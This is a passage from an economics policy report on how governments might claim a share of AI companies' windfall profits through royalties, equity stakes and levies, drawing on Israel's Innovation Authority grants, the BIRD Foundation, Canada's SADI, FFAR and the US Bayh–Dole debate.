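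Economists call this the hold-up problem, and in mining and oil they call a bargain that goes bad after the investment an "obsolescing bargain". It can happen even when the government is honest. Boadway and Keen trace it to an ordinary rule of efficient taxation, which is to tax most heavily whatever responds least to the tax. An existing mine responds much less than one still being planned. The temptation to change the terms also grows with success. When commodity prices were high in 2008, they report, pressure to do so was strong in Zambia, Ecuador and Venezuela. Oil then fell from $112 a barrel that summer to $60 at the end of the year, and widespread talk of windfall taxes disappeared.

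A cash-flow tax also stops being neutral if its rate changes between the refund and the payout. If the state refunds costs at 30 percent and later taxes the payout at 50 percent, the investors in the example pay $1.05 billion after the refund and receive an average of $1 billion after tax. The state could fix the rate for each project when investors put money in, so that a later increase applies only to new projects.

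Agreeing terms early lets investors pay less for their shares to account for the claim, so they don't lose something they have already paid for when the state collects. A contract is also harder to rewrite than a statute, which any later legislature can amend. An early claim that grows with profit may also leave voters less angry about a windfall. By contrast, a company that had made $400 billion and paid the public $150 million under a capped royalty would be an obvious target for a new tax, so the cap gives investors less certainty than it appears to.

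Korinek and Lockwood favour equity partly because of the worry about changing terms. In theory, a surprise one-off tax on existing capital does less damage than a permanent tax on the normal return, since the capital has already been built. They rule out the surprise tax as impractical because it would amount to expropriation, and owners would fear that the state might do it again. Taking half the shares of existing AI companies without payment would be close to such a tax. Existing models and data centres would remain, but investors in the next technology would expect similar treatment.

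AI companies have some protection against seizure that mine owners lack. A mine can run for decades on its original investment, but a model soon falls behind unless the company pays to train another, so a government that seizes too much will see the effect quickly.

Boadway and Keen (2014) find that royalties suffer from the hold-up problem and taxes on rent do not, even if the state can choose a new rate at each date. One reason loss offset helps is that investors have less money at risk. If they expect the state to take 90 percent of any payoff, they can still go ahead if it also pays 90 percent of the cost at the start, because they put up only the other 10 percent.

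### Royalty or equity when the company knows more

The comparison so far has left out the inventors. Jensen and Thursby surveyed 62 US universities about the inventions they licensed to companies and found that 71 percent of the inventions needed further help from the inventor to succeed commercially. Only 12 percent were ready for use. In their model, a university licenses an invention to a company for a fixed fee, a royalty or both, and passes part of the money to the inventor. The inventor then decides how hard to keep working, and nobody can check or enforce that effort. Without further work, the invention has no chance of success.

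An inventor paid only a fixed fee earns the same whether or not the product sells, so they stop working and the invention isn't developed further. A royalty can solve this because it pays only if the product sells. An equity stake also solves it, without raising the company's cost per sale.

Part of this argument reverses for a public agency, because the inventor in the university model receives a share of the claim, while a founder who takes public money has to pay it. A founder who keeps 70 percent of the gain from extra work has less reason to do it than one who keeps everything. A cash-flow tax doesn't fully solve this problem, since the state can refund spending on computers but not unpaid evenings of work. Savva and Taneri (2014), in *The Role of Equity, Royalty, and Fixed Fees in Technology Licensing*, rank three claims for cases where the founders' effort matters and both sides know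 equally much about the product. A fixed fee is best because it changes nothing at the margin, equity is worse because it weakens effort, and a royalty is worst because it weakens effort and also reduces sales.

Their main result is that royalties can still be useful when the company knows more than the university. Suppose some new companies are likely to have a mass-market product and others a niche one. The companies know which they are, but the university doesn't. If the university offers one equity contract generous enough for the niche companies, the mass-market companies take it too and keep most of their extra value. If it demands a larger stake, the niche companies drop out.

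The university does better by offering companies a choice between a larger stake with no royalty and a smaller stake with a royalty on each item sold. A company that expects to sell many items prefers to give up more shares, while a niche company prefers the royalty. The university can therefore infer from the choice whether a company expects high or low sales.

This may explain why universities have earned more from equity than from royalties. Stanford received shares for licensing the search algorithm to Google and had sold them for $336 million by 2005, while Google's royalties to the university were about $400,000 in 2011. Savva and Taneri suggest that equity has earned more partly because the most promising companies tend to get equity contracts. An agency that switched all its grants from royalties to shares should therefore not expect the average return on shares to stay as high.

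### How a state should finance risky research

A state can use its terms to decide which projects apply. Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021), in *Government Financing of R&D*, study a government that wants to fund research whose benefits spread beyond the company. In their model, private investors can see each project's chance of success, but the government can't. They write that the government should "target the middle", avoiding projects with a high chance of success, because investors will fund them anyway, and projects with a very low chance, because they aren't worth their cost even to society.

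Suppose every project returns $5 for each dollar spent if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Private investors will fund any project with a better than 20 percent chance of success. The government offers to pay 99 cents of every dollar, leaving the founder to pay one cent, and the founder owes $4.90 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A founder with a 30 percent chance would gain an average of 50 cents per dollar with private money and only 2 cents with the government's, so they choose private money. A founder with a 15 percent chance can't get private money but gains an average of half a cent from the government's offer. A founder with less than a 10 percent chance would lose money on average even with the government's offer. The government loses an average of about 25 cents per dollar on a project with a 15 percent chance, which is worth paying if the knowledge the project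 creates is worth more than that to everyone else.

Most real schemes do roughly the opposite. Lach and colleagues note that these schemes typically ask companies to put in a substantial share of the money and charge zero or negative interest. If the government in the example covered the whole cost and asked only for its dollar back after a success, the founder with a 30 percent chance would gain $1.20 on average, more than twice what private investors offer. The government would be paying for research that would have happened anyway. A royalty capped at 1.5 times the grant has the same weakness, because that founder would still gain $1.05 on average.

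Taking $4.90 out of every $5 leaves the founder little reason to work hard. When Lach and colleagues add a choice of effort to the model, the best policy may include a contract with a lower repayment and more of the founder's own money at stake. In the model, the government never needs more than two contracts, and equity stakes could serve equally well. However, the model rules out combining public and private money in one project, which AI companies do, and it doesn't include the rare, enormous successes that a windfall claim is meant for.

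Theory predicts whether each claim raises or lowers investment, but the size of the effect has to be measured. Lach and colleagues cite several studies of existing subsidies and loans, most of which found that public money led companies to do research they would not otherwise have done, though the effect varied widely between programmes. Subsidies are an imperfect guide to how companies would respond to a windfall claim, because every project receives the subsidy at the start, while the claim comes years later and only after a success. Founders who are short of cash may care much more about the subsidy. Venture capital funds are likely to be more sensitive to the claim, since they rely on a few very large successes to pay for their failures.

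## How royalty-based innovation grants work

Israel has made royalty grants to companies since the 1980s, and a public agency called the Israel Innovation Authority now runs the scheme.

### From award to last payment

A young company usually applies for a grant while it is raising money from private investors. Under the Israel Innovation Authority's *Startup Fund*, the grant covers 60 percent of the earliest funding round, 50 percent of the next or 30 percent of the one after that. The largest grant is 15 million shekels, a little over $5 million, and private investors must supply the rest of the round. The Authority receives no shares or voting rights in the company.

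Once the product brings in revenue, the company pays 3 to 5 percent of that revenue each year until it has repaid the grant plus interest, according to the Israel Innovation Authority. Israel's statute, *The Encouragement of Research, Development and Technological Innovation in the Industry Law* (1984), applies the royalty to any income from the product and its accompanying services, including income that goes to an affiliated company. The state can collect unpaid royalties the way it collects taxes. A company that goes into liquidation before finishing the research owes the state the grant amount, unless a committee waives the debt.

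When a company receives several grants for the same know-how, it must also use revenue from a product that sells to repay the grant for a related project that failed (Israel Innovation Authority, 2025).

At a 3 percent royalty rate, a company with a $2 million grant needs about $67 million of sales to repay it, before interest. For most grants applied for since October 2023, the interest rate is one percentage point above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, or 4 percent if that is higher, according to the law firm Goldfarb's *Revisions to the Israeli Innovation Authority Rules* (2023). Interest at 4 percent on $2 million is $80,000 a year, so a company paying 3 percent on annual sales below about $2.7 million owes more each year.

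The Authority also uses the contract to keep factories in Israel. A company that makes a quarter to half of the product abroad has to repay 120 percent of the grant plus interest, and one that makes half or more abroad has to repay 150 percent. Otherwise, repayments are capped at the grant plus interest, so the Authority earns no profit on successful projects to offset its losses on failed ones.

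### When the know-how leaves Israel

A foreign buyer could take the technology abroad before the company has sold anything. Israel therefore requires a company to get permission before it transfers funded know-how out of the country, and the penalty for doing so without permission is up to three years in prison. Permission usually comes with a charge. In an older note on the rules, the law firm FBC sets out the formula in words, which amounts to

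payment = (G / R) × P,

where G is the total of the grants, R is what the company spent on the research and P is the sale price. If a foreign buyer takes over the whole company, R is all its research spending and P is the price of the company. The payment can't be less than the grants plus interest, and the company subtracts any royalties it has already paid.

Suppose a company received a $2 million grant towards $20 million of research, and a foreign buyer pays $400 million for the company. Before interest, the formula gives (2 / 20) × 400, or $40 million. However, the payment is capped at six times the grant ($12 million), or three times ($6 million) if the buyer keeps the research jobs in Israel for at least three years. According to FBC, the buyer qualifies for the lower cap by keeping 75 percent of the research staff.

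Without the caps, this charge would work much like a shareholding, because the state paid a tenth of the research costs and would get a tenth of the price. The higher cap applies whenever the price is more than six times the research spending, whatever the size of the grant. In the example, that means any price above $120 million, so a buyer who paid $40 billion for the same company would still owe $12 million.

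Most sales are much smaller. The Authority reports that the median payment by start-ups between 2005 and 2024 was less than 1.5 times the grant, so the six-times cap did not affect the typical deal. It matters only for the rare company that becomes very valuable.

Under the rules FBC describes, the part of the charge above the grant and interest also falls to zero over seven years, starting three years after the research ends. But the restriction on moving know-how continues after the royalty ends, so a company can't escape it by repaying the grant early.

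If a company licenses know-how abroad instead of selling it, the state takes a share of the licence revenue equal to G / R, up to six times the grants plus interest. A multinational that licenses the know-how to its own foreign subsidiaries gets easier terms and pays 5 percent of the licence revenue, up to 1.5 times the grants plus interest.

### How BIRD and Canada set their terms

The Israeli and US governments jointly run the BIRD Foundation, which funds projects that an Israeli and an American company carry out together. Under its *Cooperation and Project Funding Agreement* (2026), the foundation pays up to half the cost, and the companies can't use other grants from either government to cover their half. The companies then pay 5 percent of the product's gross sales, with no time limit, until they reach a cap. The cap is 100 percent of the grant if they finish paying in the first year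 after the project, and it rises in steps to 150 percent from the fifth year. BIRD adjusts these sums for US inflation. The rising cap works like interest and rewards a company that sells well early.

BIRD's takeover terms are more lenient than those of Israel's own scheme. If a buyer gains control of a company that received a BIRD grant, the company repays 80 percent of the grant, minus anything it has already paid, and owes nothing more. A company bought for billions would therefore pay less than one that sold its product steadily for five years.

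Companies with revenue below $2 million can instead pay 7 percent of the growth in their total revenue since the first full year after signing, for at most five years. Using total revenue avoids arguments over which sales belong to the funded product, but the company also pays on growth unrelated to the grant.

The choice of method can greatly affect how much a company repays. In one example from the BIRD Foundation's *BIRD Repayment Models* (2025), a company's revenue doubles in three years and reaches twelve times its starting level after nine. Under the small-company method, it repays a third of its grant because its five-year repayment period ends before the fastest growth. If it uses its right to postpone the first payment by two years, it repays slightly more than the grant. Under the ordinary method, it repays 1.75 times the grant, not adjusted for inflation.

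Canada's Strategic Aerospace and Defence Initiative (SADI) didn't set a company's repayment rate until the research was over. According to Industry Canada, a government department, the rate was the government's contribution divided by the company's total revenue that year times the number of repayment years, usually 15. A company that received $10 million and had $45 million of revenue would pay a rate of 10 / (15 × 45), or 1.48 percent. If its revenue stayed the same, it would repay $10 million over 15 years.

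The company paid nothing in a year when its revenue fell. When revenue grew by more than 9 percent, it paid 1.5 times the usual amount. In the department's example, revenue rises 11 percent to $50 million in the first year and the company pays $1.11 million. If revenue kept growing at that pace, total payments would reach the usual cap of 150 percent of the contribution in the ninth year.

Because the government set the rate late, it did not have to forecast sales before anyone knew whether the research would work. But a company with ten times another's revenue got a tenth of the rate, so both would pay the same amount. The government's claim grew only with revenue growth after the rate was set, and only up to the cap.

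The Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research (FFAR), an American research funder, is willing to collect more. Under its *Patent, Intellectual Property & Technology Licensing Policy* (2025), start-ups typically pay 3 to 5 percent of net revenue and other recipients 1 to 3 percent. Payments start only after an invention has brought in between $750,000 and $2 million, and total payments are usually capped at two to four times the award. FFAR may also accept a small non-voting stake in a start-up instead of royalties. It warns that it can't rely on this income because the amount and timing are unpredictable.

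| Scheme | Rate | Base | Most it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel Innovation Authority | 3–5% | Revenue from the funded product | Grant plus interest; up to 6 times that if know-how leaves |
| BIRD Foundation, ordinary | 5% | Gross sales of the product | 100–150% of the grant, plus inflation |
| BIRD Foundation, small companies | 7% | Growth in total revenue, for up to 5 years | 90–120% of the grant, plus inflation |
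| Industry Canada (SADI) | Set after the research | Total revenue, for up to 15 years | Usually 150% of the contribution |
| FFAR | 1–5% | Net revenue from the invention | Usually 2–4 times the award |

All of these schemes cap repayment. Even at the highest cap in the table, six times the grant, the windfall company in the earlier example would repay only $600 million before interest, or 0.15 percent of its profit.

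### What a state could offer an AI developer

A royalty contract requires the company's consent, and a leading AI developer has little reason to sign one for a grant of the usual size. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, and at that rate the Startup Fund's largest grant would cover about 80 minutes of its spending. OpenAI also wouldn't qualify, because the fund excludes companies that had more than 30 million shekels (about $10 million) of income in the previous year.

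A bigger grant doesn't solve the problem, because a founder who expects a windfall also expects a royalty to be expensive. In the earlier example with a 1 percent chance of a windfall, the uncapped 5 percent royalty cost the company more than five times its $100 million grant on average. Private investors who expected the same odds would offer far better terms. The founder would gladly accept the capped royalty, but it does not capture the windfall.

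A bargain between the two is possible. An uncapped royalty of 1 percent would cost the company about $104 million on average, roughly what it receives, and would collect $10 billion from the windfall. A low uncapped rate is much better for sharing windfall gains than a high capped one. But the two sides have to agree on the odds of a windfall. A founder who puts them at 5 percent would expect to pay about five times as much, and would turn the offer down.

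Agencies also tend to avoid the companies that attract the most private money. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Innovation Authority Funding Policy for Early-Stage Startups* reports that the Startup Fund gave 90 percent of its money to fields where private capital is scarce or only moderately available. The Authority's *Innovation Authority Activity in 2025* reports that cybersecurity companies received about 28 percent of private early-stage investment in Israel that year but less than 1 percent of the Authority's.

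This follows the advice of Lach and colleagues not to fund projects that investors would fund anyway, but it leaves the state with few claims on the companies that investors find most promising. AI windfalls could still come from a field that is less popular with investors. The Startup Fund favours semiconductors, among other fields, and a chip company could make a fortune by selling to AI developers.

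States can offer data as well as money, and data may be their best bargaining tool, since nobody else can sell a national health service's patient records. If a company used those records to build a diagnostic model and sold it separately, a royalty on that model would be simple. It would be much harder to work out how much of a general chatbot's revenue came from patient records that were a tiny fraction of its training data. BIRD's contract addresses a similar problem. When a funded component is sold as part of a larger product, the foundation and the company agree on the component's share of the price, and if they can't agree, the foundation decides. A large AI developer would probably not give a government that power. Patients may also object to the sale of their records, whatever the royalty.

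Public computing power would appeal mainly to university groups and small start-ups, because the largest developers already buy enormous amounts of computing power themselves. Early deals could still be worthwhile, because a start-up that needs a few months on a public supercomputer may accept a 1 percent royalty that it would refuse once it had rich investors.

Land and electricity matter more to the big companies, which need grid-connected sites for data centres. But the company that owns the data centre is often not the one that sells the AI model. In that case, a royalty in the lease would cover income from renting out computers, unless the state also got the model's developer to sign. A government that wants payment for scarce land or power can charge more for it instead, as Ohio does with its rules for data centres.

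New York City is trying a version of this with university laboratories. Custer (2026), in *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer*, reports that the city awarded New York University $29.2 million in October towards a laboratory for making quantum devices. In return, the city gets a share of revenue from technologies developed there and seats on the laboratory's executive board. The university is contributing another $255 million, so the city is paying about a tenth of the total. In November the city also committed $15.8 million to two engineering laboratories at Vanderbilt University's Manhattan campus, in return for a share of revenue from intellectual property developed there over ten years. Several innovation experts told Custer that they hadn't seen a city make such a deal before. The arrangement works partly because a university wants a building in one particular place, whereas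 an AI developer can usually choose among many locations.

### A federal share of university patent income

A state might also offer patents, and the United States has argued for more than forty years about whether to charge for them. By 1980 the federal government owned about 28,000 patents from research it had funded and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. That year Congress passed the Bayh–Dole Act, which lets universities own inventions they make with federal money and license them to companies.

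The version of the Bayh-Dole Act that the Senate passed would have recovered money from universities when federally funded research led to windfall profits, according to Woodson (2026) in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* The final law left this clause out and gave the government a free licence to use the inventions, but no right to royalties.

In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that the government was getting no return on the research it funds, and proposed that it claim up to half of universities' royalties from the resulting patents. The lawyers Chan and Tierney (2026) conclude in *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal* that the government would need new authority to do this. Congress could pass a law, though they think it would be hard to persuade. Agencies could instead write royalty terms into new research grants,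 but the money might take decades to arrive because inventions take so long to reach the market. They think the most practical option is perhaps a voluntary scheme, in which universities would give up part of their royalties in return for benefits such as government help with the cost of patent lawsuits.

Universities object that they reinvest this income in research. Chan and Tierney acknowledge that royalties often barely cover the cost of patenting and licensing, so many universities have little to spare. By the r/m rule, taking half the royalties would push any licensing office with a margin below 50 percent into a loss. The lawyers suggest requiring the government to put much of its share back into the same universities or fields.

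Another weakness of the proposal as a claim on windfalls is that it takes a share of what the university receives rather than of what the company earns. Half of Google's royalties to Stanford in 2011 would have been about $200,000. Unless the claim also covered equity, the government would have got nothing from the far larger sum that Stanford made by selling its Google shares.

Woodson proposes a claim on the companies instead. They would pay nothing until they had recovered their costs, then perhaps 5 to 10 percent of net profit until they had repaid some multiple of the public's investment. A company with a blockbuster product, for example one with more than $500 million of revenue a year, would pay a larger share, such as 20 percent of its profit. The windfall company would then pay about $80 billion of its $400 billion, if its patents lasted long enough, because payments would end when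 the original patents expired. The ordinary successful company, with $4 billion of revenue over ten years, would never reach the top rate.

This design is far better for sharing in a windfall, but it probably wouldn't cover most AI developers. Companies learned much of what they know about neural networks from published papers and the graduates they hired, and they don't need a patent licence for either.

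Lutnick's idea was still only a suggestion when Woodson wrote about it in the summer of 2026, and the dispute has continued since. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) calls it a "profoundly bad idea" to manage federally funded research like a government venture fund. Meanwhile, Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* that Lutnick's department planned in July 2026 to require seven technology companies to hand over equity in return for federal funding.

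## What innovation agencies recovered, and how firms responded

Lutnick says the US government gets no return on the research it funds. Israel's government has collected royalties on its research grants since the 1980s, so its experience is a fair test of how much money royalties raise. Economists have also studied which Israeli companies avoid the grants and how the grants affect those that take them.

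### What Israel got back

The economist Manuel Trajtenberg reviewed the scheme in 2000. By his figures, the royalties companies paid equaled less than a tenth of the year's grants in 1988 and about a third by 1999.

Companies pay royalties on grants they received years earlier, so neither figure is a recovery rate. The grant budget more than tripled over those eleven years, growing by about 12 percent a year. If a typical royalty arrived five years after the grant, the 1999 payments came from grants made when the budget was little more than half its 1999 size, and the state was recovering close to 60 percent of its money, before adjusting for inflation. The recovery rate would be 47 percent with a three-year delay and 74 percent with a seven-year delay.

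Any figure in that range is high for research. Conti explains in *Evaluating Government R&D Grants to Startups* that a company in those years normally stopped paying once it had repaid 100 percent of its grant. To recover 60 percent overall, the state therefore needed at least 60 percent of the money to go to companies whose products sold. It probably reached that level because most of the money went to established companies. Startups got about 20 percent of the grants between 1995 and 1999, and the agency tended to pay the largest share of the budget for projects that substantially improved an existing product or process.

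The Israel Innovation Authority collects royalties through its Tamura Fund, which returns them to the research budget to pay for new grants. If royalties recover 60 percent of each round of grants, one shekel of tax money eventually pays for 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, shekels of grants. Royalties can therefore add substantially to an agency's grants even if it never makes a profit.

Since then the state has let companies repay more slowly. Solomon, in *Israel Innovation Authority eases rules on tech firms*, reported that small companies, which made up 99 percent of grant recipients, would pay 3 percent of sales instead of 3.5 percent from July 2017. Companies in traditional industries such as textiles would pay 1.3 percent. Before interest, a company with a $2 million grant and $10 million of annual sales needs 6.7 years to repay at 3 percent, compared with 5.7 years at the old rate. The state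 gets the same amount a year later, with interest, and loses money only if the company fails during that extra year.

### Why startups repay less

Startups fail more often than the established companies that dominated the scheme in the 1990s. Conti's sample consists of 1,639 Israeli startups that went public, were acquired or closed between 1991 and 2014, and 940 of them closed. If grant recipients failed at the same rate and those that closed repaid nothing, the other 43 percent would have to repay 2.3 times their grants on average for the state to break even, but an ordinary royalty stops at the grant plus interest.

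The charge for moving know-how abroad can be higher, but the median payment was under 1.5 times the grant. If every startup that didn't close had paid 1.5 times its grant, the state would have recovered 64 cents on the dollar. This estimate is rough because Conti's sample includes startups that never took a grant, and some startups that closed may have paid royalties first.

The Israel Innovation Authority publishes this median in a guide for investors, who want to know what a typical sale will cost them. The average is more useful to taxpayers because it reflects the largest payments. Suppose 100 startups receive equal grants, and 90 pay back 1.2 times the grant while ten pay the maximum of six times. The median is 1.2, but the average is 1.68, and the ten largest payers supply 36 percent of the money. The median could also be 1.2 if no startup paid more than 1.5 times its grant. A median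 under 1.5 therefore doesn't show whether a few successes supplied much of the money.

Conti found that startups that won at least one grant received about $2 million on average, but the median was only about $0.74 million. The half of recipients with the larger grants must therefore have received at least four-fifths of the money, so how much the state got back from startups depended mostly on how that half did.

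The Israel Innovation Authority doesn't seem to make raising more money from royalties a priority. In June 2025, when its council members reviewed the 2024 accounts, they asked for a discussion later that year about its "royalty asset" and how to increase it. In December they dropped the item after talks with the members concerned.

### The startups that stayed away

Israel's rules on moving know-how abroad affect which firms apply for grants. A startup that expects a foreign company to buy it has good reason not to apply. Conti tested whether startups behave this way.

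In her sample of Israeli startups, 138 went public and 561 were acquired. Foreign companies made 430 of those acquisitions, and 85 percent of the foreign buyers were American. Only about a third of the startups had ever applied for a grant. The share was 51 percent in semiconductors and 13 percent among internet companies, and it was 25 percent in the Tel Aviv district compared with 42 percent elsewhere.

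Taking a grant may itself put off a foreign buyer, so simply comparing applicants with other startups would mislead. Conti instead estimated each startup's chance of a foreign purchase using only information available before it would have first applied. If founders form sensible expectations, their forecast errors should be unrelated to anything they could have known at that point. The startups that applied were the ones with a low expected chance of a foreign purchase. This result held up when she checked it against a change in the rules on taking funded know-how abroad.

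Some of the gap between industries may have nothing to do with the rules. An internet startup needs less laboratory work than a chip designer, and in most years it could probably raise private money more easily. But whether startups stay away because of the rules or because they don't need the money, the state ends up with no claim on their windfall gains.

Conti sees an advantage in this sorting, because Israel wanted to support companies that would stay, and the charge on transfers led companies to reveal whether they planned to. The charge works like the choice of contracts in Savva and Taneri's model. The drawback is that the startups most attractive to foreign buyers are likely to include some of the most valuable. Foreign companies bought 53 percent of the startups with foreign venture capital and 25 percent of those with only Israeli venture capital.

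She also asked whether the grants helped the companies that took them. To estimate this, she used the appointment of a new Chief Scientist, the official who ran the scheme, because it changed how much grant money was available for reasons unrelated to any one startup's quality. Among startups that had applied, 1 percent more grant money raised the chance of going public or finding a buyer by about 5 percent. The grants had no measurable effect on the chance that the buyer would be foreign. Recipients later raised more money from investors, but not from foreign venture capital funds.

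The estimate of 5 percent can't hold for large changes in funding. In the whole sample, 43 percent of startups went public or were acquired. If each 1 percent increase in funding raised that chance by 5 percent, a 20 percent increase would push it above 100 percent. A new Chief Scientist may also have changed which projects won funding, or arrived as the market for startups was improving. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. These results come from a conference draft; Conti published the study in 2018.

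### How companies reacted to the royalty

Conti's study covers the rules on moving know-how, which can cost far more than the royalty. Evidence on the royalty itself is thinner, and some of it comes from an argument in the Israel Innovation Authority's council on 29 December 2025.

The Authority funds consortia in which companies and university laboratories work together on technology that is still some way from a product. It had not been charging the companies a royalty. Dror Bin, the Authority's chief executive, told the council it could start by charging half the usual rate and reviewing the effects after three years, or by charging the full rate and reviewing them sooner. He recommended the half rate, to limit the damage if companies lost interest. Asked about a known difficulty in calculating how much these companies would owe, he said neither option solved it.

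Alon Stopel, the council's chair and Israel's Chief Scientist, wanted to wait three years before deciding. He said that large companies were submitting fewer applications to the programmes that bring university research into industry, and that two had stopped applying to one of them, citing the royalty. He thought it was self-defeating for the state to add money to those programmes because too little university research reached the market, while charging a royalty that drove applicants away. The council had approved a royalty in a related programme less than a year earlier, and companies hadn't begun to pay it.

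Another member doubted the royalty would discourage anyone much. He also thought that, in fairness, a company that succeeds with public money should return it, because the state shared the risk. The council settled on the half rate for consortia that file their first documents from 30 June 2026. It refused to make the full rate automatic after three years.

Two companies are a small sample, and a company that wants to avoid a royalty has an incentive to blame the royalty for its departure, but these two did give up the grants. Large companies like these are also the applicants one would expect to leave first, because they can pay for their own research. A grant that they must repay out of sales is worth little more to them than a cheap loan, and the paperwork may cost more than the loan saves.

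The 2029 review may not settle the argument. Forming a consortium can take more than a year, so only a few will have started work by then, and hardly any will have products to pay royalties on. The council will see whether applications fell, but demand was already low before the change, and the same terms apply to every new consortium, so there will be no royalty-free group for comparison. The Authority also missed an earlier chance to learn from a change in its terms. In September 2023 the council asked to hear about the effects of a change in the interest rate on grants, but it dropped the item in December because there was no more information to present.

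### The American clause on reasonable prices

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research, had a similar argument in the 1990s over a condition that brought in no money. Its scientists often work with drug companies under cooperative research agreements, which usually give the company the first chance to license any resulting invention. In 1989, after public anger over the price of AZT, the first AIDS drug, the NIH added a clause to these agreements requiring the price of any product from the joint work to bear a reasonable relationship to the public's investment and to patients' needs.

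Drug companies objected, and some refused to sign. In 1995 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause, saying it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations". The number of agreements rose sharply in the following years, and opponents of conditions on public research have cited the episode ever since.

Critics answer that much of the rise came from a new, simpler kind of agreement, under which a company only supplies the NIH with research materials. The NIH introduced it at around the same time, so the totals before and after aren't comparable. Drug companies were also spending more on research in the late 1990s, for reasons unrelated to the clause. The figures therefore don't show how many collaborations the clause prevented, although companies' complaints at the time leave little doubt that it prevented some.

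Even if Varmus was right, the lesson for royalties is limited. A company that signed the clause couldn't work out what it would cost, because it couldn't know what price the government would later accept. That uncertainty would be greatest for a very successful drug, much like the hold-up problem in mining. When a company agrees to pay 5 percent of sales up to a fixed cap, it knows the most it could have to pay.

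### Whether the grants changed what companies did

Saul Lach, one of the economists who later advised governments to "target the middle", studied Israeli manufacturers in the 1990s to see whether grants displaced research that companies would have paid for themselves. In 2002 he reported that an extra shekel of subsidy led small companies to spend about 11 more shekels of their own on research. Large companies spent less of their own money, but the drop was not statistically significant. Because most of the money went to large companies, a shekel of subsidy led, on average, to only 0.23 shekels of extra private research, which was also not statistically significant.

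An effect of 11 to 1 is hard to take at face value, but other research has also found a difference between small and large companies. Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Government Startup Grants, Signaling, and Corporate Governance*, cite an Italian study that compared companies scoring just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. The grants didn't raise research spending on average, but they did for small companies.

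Lach's result and the repayment figures suggest a conflict between recovering grant money and increasing research. The established companies that took most of the money in the 1990s were the most likely to have products to sell and to repay, but the grants changed their research least. Small companies did more research because of the grants, but startups, at least, often failed before repaying anything. An agency that tries to raise its recovery rate by choosing safer companies will tend to fund work that would have happened anyway.

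Mugerman and Winter ask whether a grant helps a startup beyond the cash it provides. Investors can't easily judge a young company, and an award from a panel of experts may persuade them that it is a good one. The study used 11,138 applications to the Israel Innovation Authority between 2002 and 2020, 6,083 of which were approved. About 3.5 percent of the applications came from companies that later went public. After allowing for factors such as the company's age and industry, they found that a grant was linked to a rise of roughly one percentage point in the likelihood of going public.

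The Authority picks companies that look promising, so they would probably have done better than the rest even without the money. The effect of the grant itself can be estimated because approval rates change over the year. The Authority approves about 63 percent of the applications that arrive in January, when it has a full year's money, and the rate then falls until September. A startup that happens to apply in January is therefore more likely to win for a reason unrelated to its quality. Using this difference, Mugerman and Winter estimate that a grant raises the chance of going public by 30 to 37 percentage points.

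That can't be true of grant recipients in general, since only 4 percent of the successful applications came from companies that went public. At best it describes the few startups whose approval depended on the month they applied. The method also magnifies small errors. After the same adjustments, applying in January raised the chance of approval by only about 4 to 5 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies any difference in success between January applicants and the rest by 20 or more. If well-run startups were slightly more likely to apply in January, and this made January applicants one point more likely to go public, the method would attribute an effect of at least 20 points to the grants.

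Mugerman and Winter have some answers. January applicants resemble the others in observable characteristics, and among startups that the Authority turned down, those that applied in January were no more likely to go public. But their tests of statistical significance also rely on only five broad industry groups, which is too few for such tests to be reliable. The one-point estimate is probably closer to the truth, even though it may partly reflect the Authority's skill at picking winners.

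They also argue that the endorsement matters more than the money. January applicants who won didn't get larger awards than other winners, and startups that got a larger share of their requested budget weren't noticeably more likely to go public. The second point is weak evidence, because the Authority decides how much of each budget to pay and may well give a larger share to companies with fewer alternatives. Howell (2017), which Mugerman and Winter discuss, reached the opposite conclusion in a study of US Department of Energy grants. The grants roughly doubled a startup's chance of getting venture capital, apparently because the money paid for prototypes, and there was little sign that the award changed investors' opinions.

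If the endorsement does help startups raise private money, an agency can ask for better terms in return. A startup might then accept a royalty costing somewhat more than its grant. This would work best for unknown companies at an agency that rejects many applicants. The Authority approved 75 percent of applications in 2007 and 36 percent in 2020, so an award in 2020 was a stronger signal to investors. A well-known AI developer that investors are already competing to fund would gain almost nothing from the endorsement.

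### What the Israeli experience leaves open about AI

All the repayments in the Israeli record come from capped contracts. Founders hoping for a windfall accept these far more readily than uncapped ones, so the thousands of Israeli applications don't show how many companies would accept an uncapped royalty.

The caps also limited what the state could collect, so its modest recoveries don't show that a share of revenue raises little money. A low uncapped rate might have brought in far more or kept the best companies away.

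The Authority favors fields with little private capital, so the companies it funds are also a poor guide to AI. According to the Israel Innovation Authority, medical devices, advanced manufacturing and digital health received about 51 percent of its early-stage money in 2025 and about 12 percent of private early-stage investment. Farming, food and water technology received 11 percent of the Authority's money and 1 percent of private investment. Companies in these fields take longer to reach the market, and many will never sell a product that can be copied at almost no cost, as software can. A successful AI company could repay a grant much faster, but it could also more easily do without one.

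Because the best-placed startups tend to stay out, a voluntary royalty scheme probably collects less than a compulsory levy at the same rate on the same kinds of company, provided the companies are still founded under the levy. Neither Conti's results nor Lach's can show how many companies a levy would prevent, because Israeli startups that disliked the terms could turn to private investors who charged no royalty, whereas a company facing a levy would have to pay, move abroad or not start at all. Founders do seem to think about such claims years in advance, since Conti found that they respond to a charge due only if they sell to a foreign buyer.

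There may also be few people who can say how well the grants work. The Authority chose a contractor only in 2025 to help it build a common measure for comparing its programmes, and its staff told the council that a programme's effects take years to appear. By the time anyone can measure the effects of a royalty on AI products, the products will have changed several times. An agency that wants an answer sooner could offer randomly chosen applicants a low uncapped royalty and the rest the usual capped one, and count how many in each group sign.

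## Levies on AI revenue and excess profits

A legislature can impose a levy without companies' consent, so a levy reaches those that would turn down a royalty grant. After a boom, legislators usually want to tax excess profit, but company accounts don't report it, so each statute needs its own definition.

### Three definitions of excess profit

One definition compares a company's profit with its own past. If π is this year's profit, B is the average profit over some earlier years and g is an allowance for growth, the excess E is

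E = π − (1 + g) × B.

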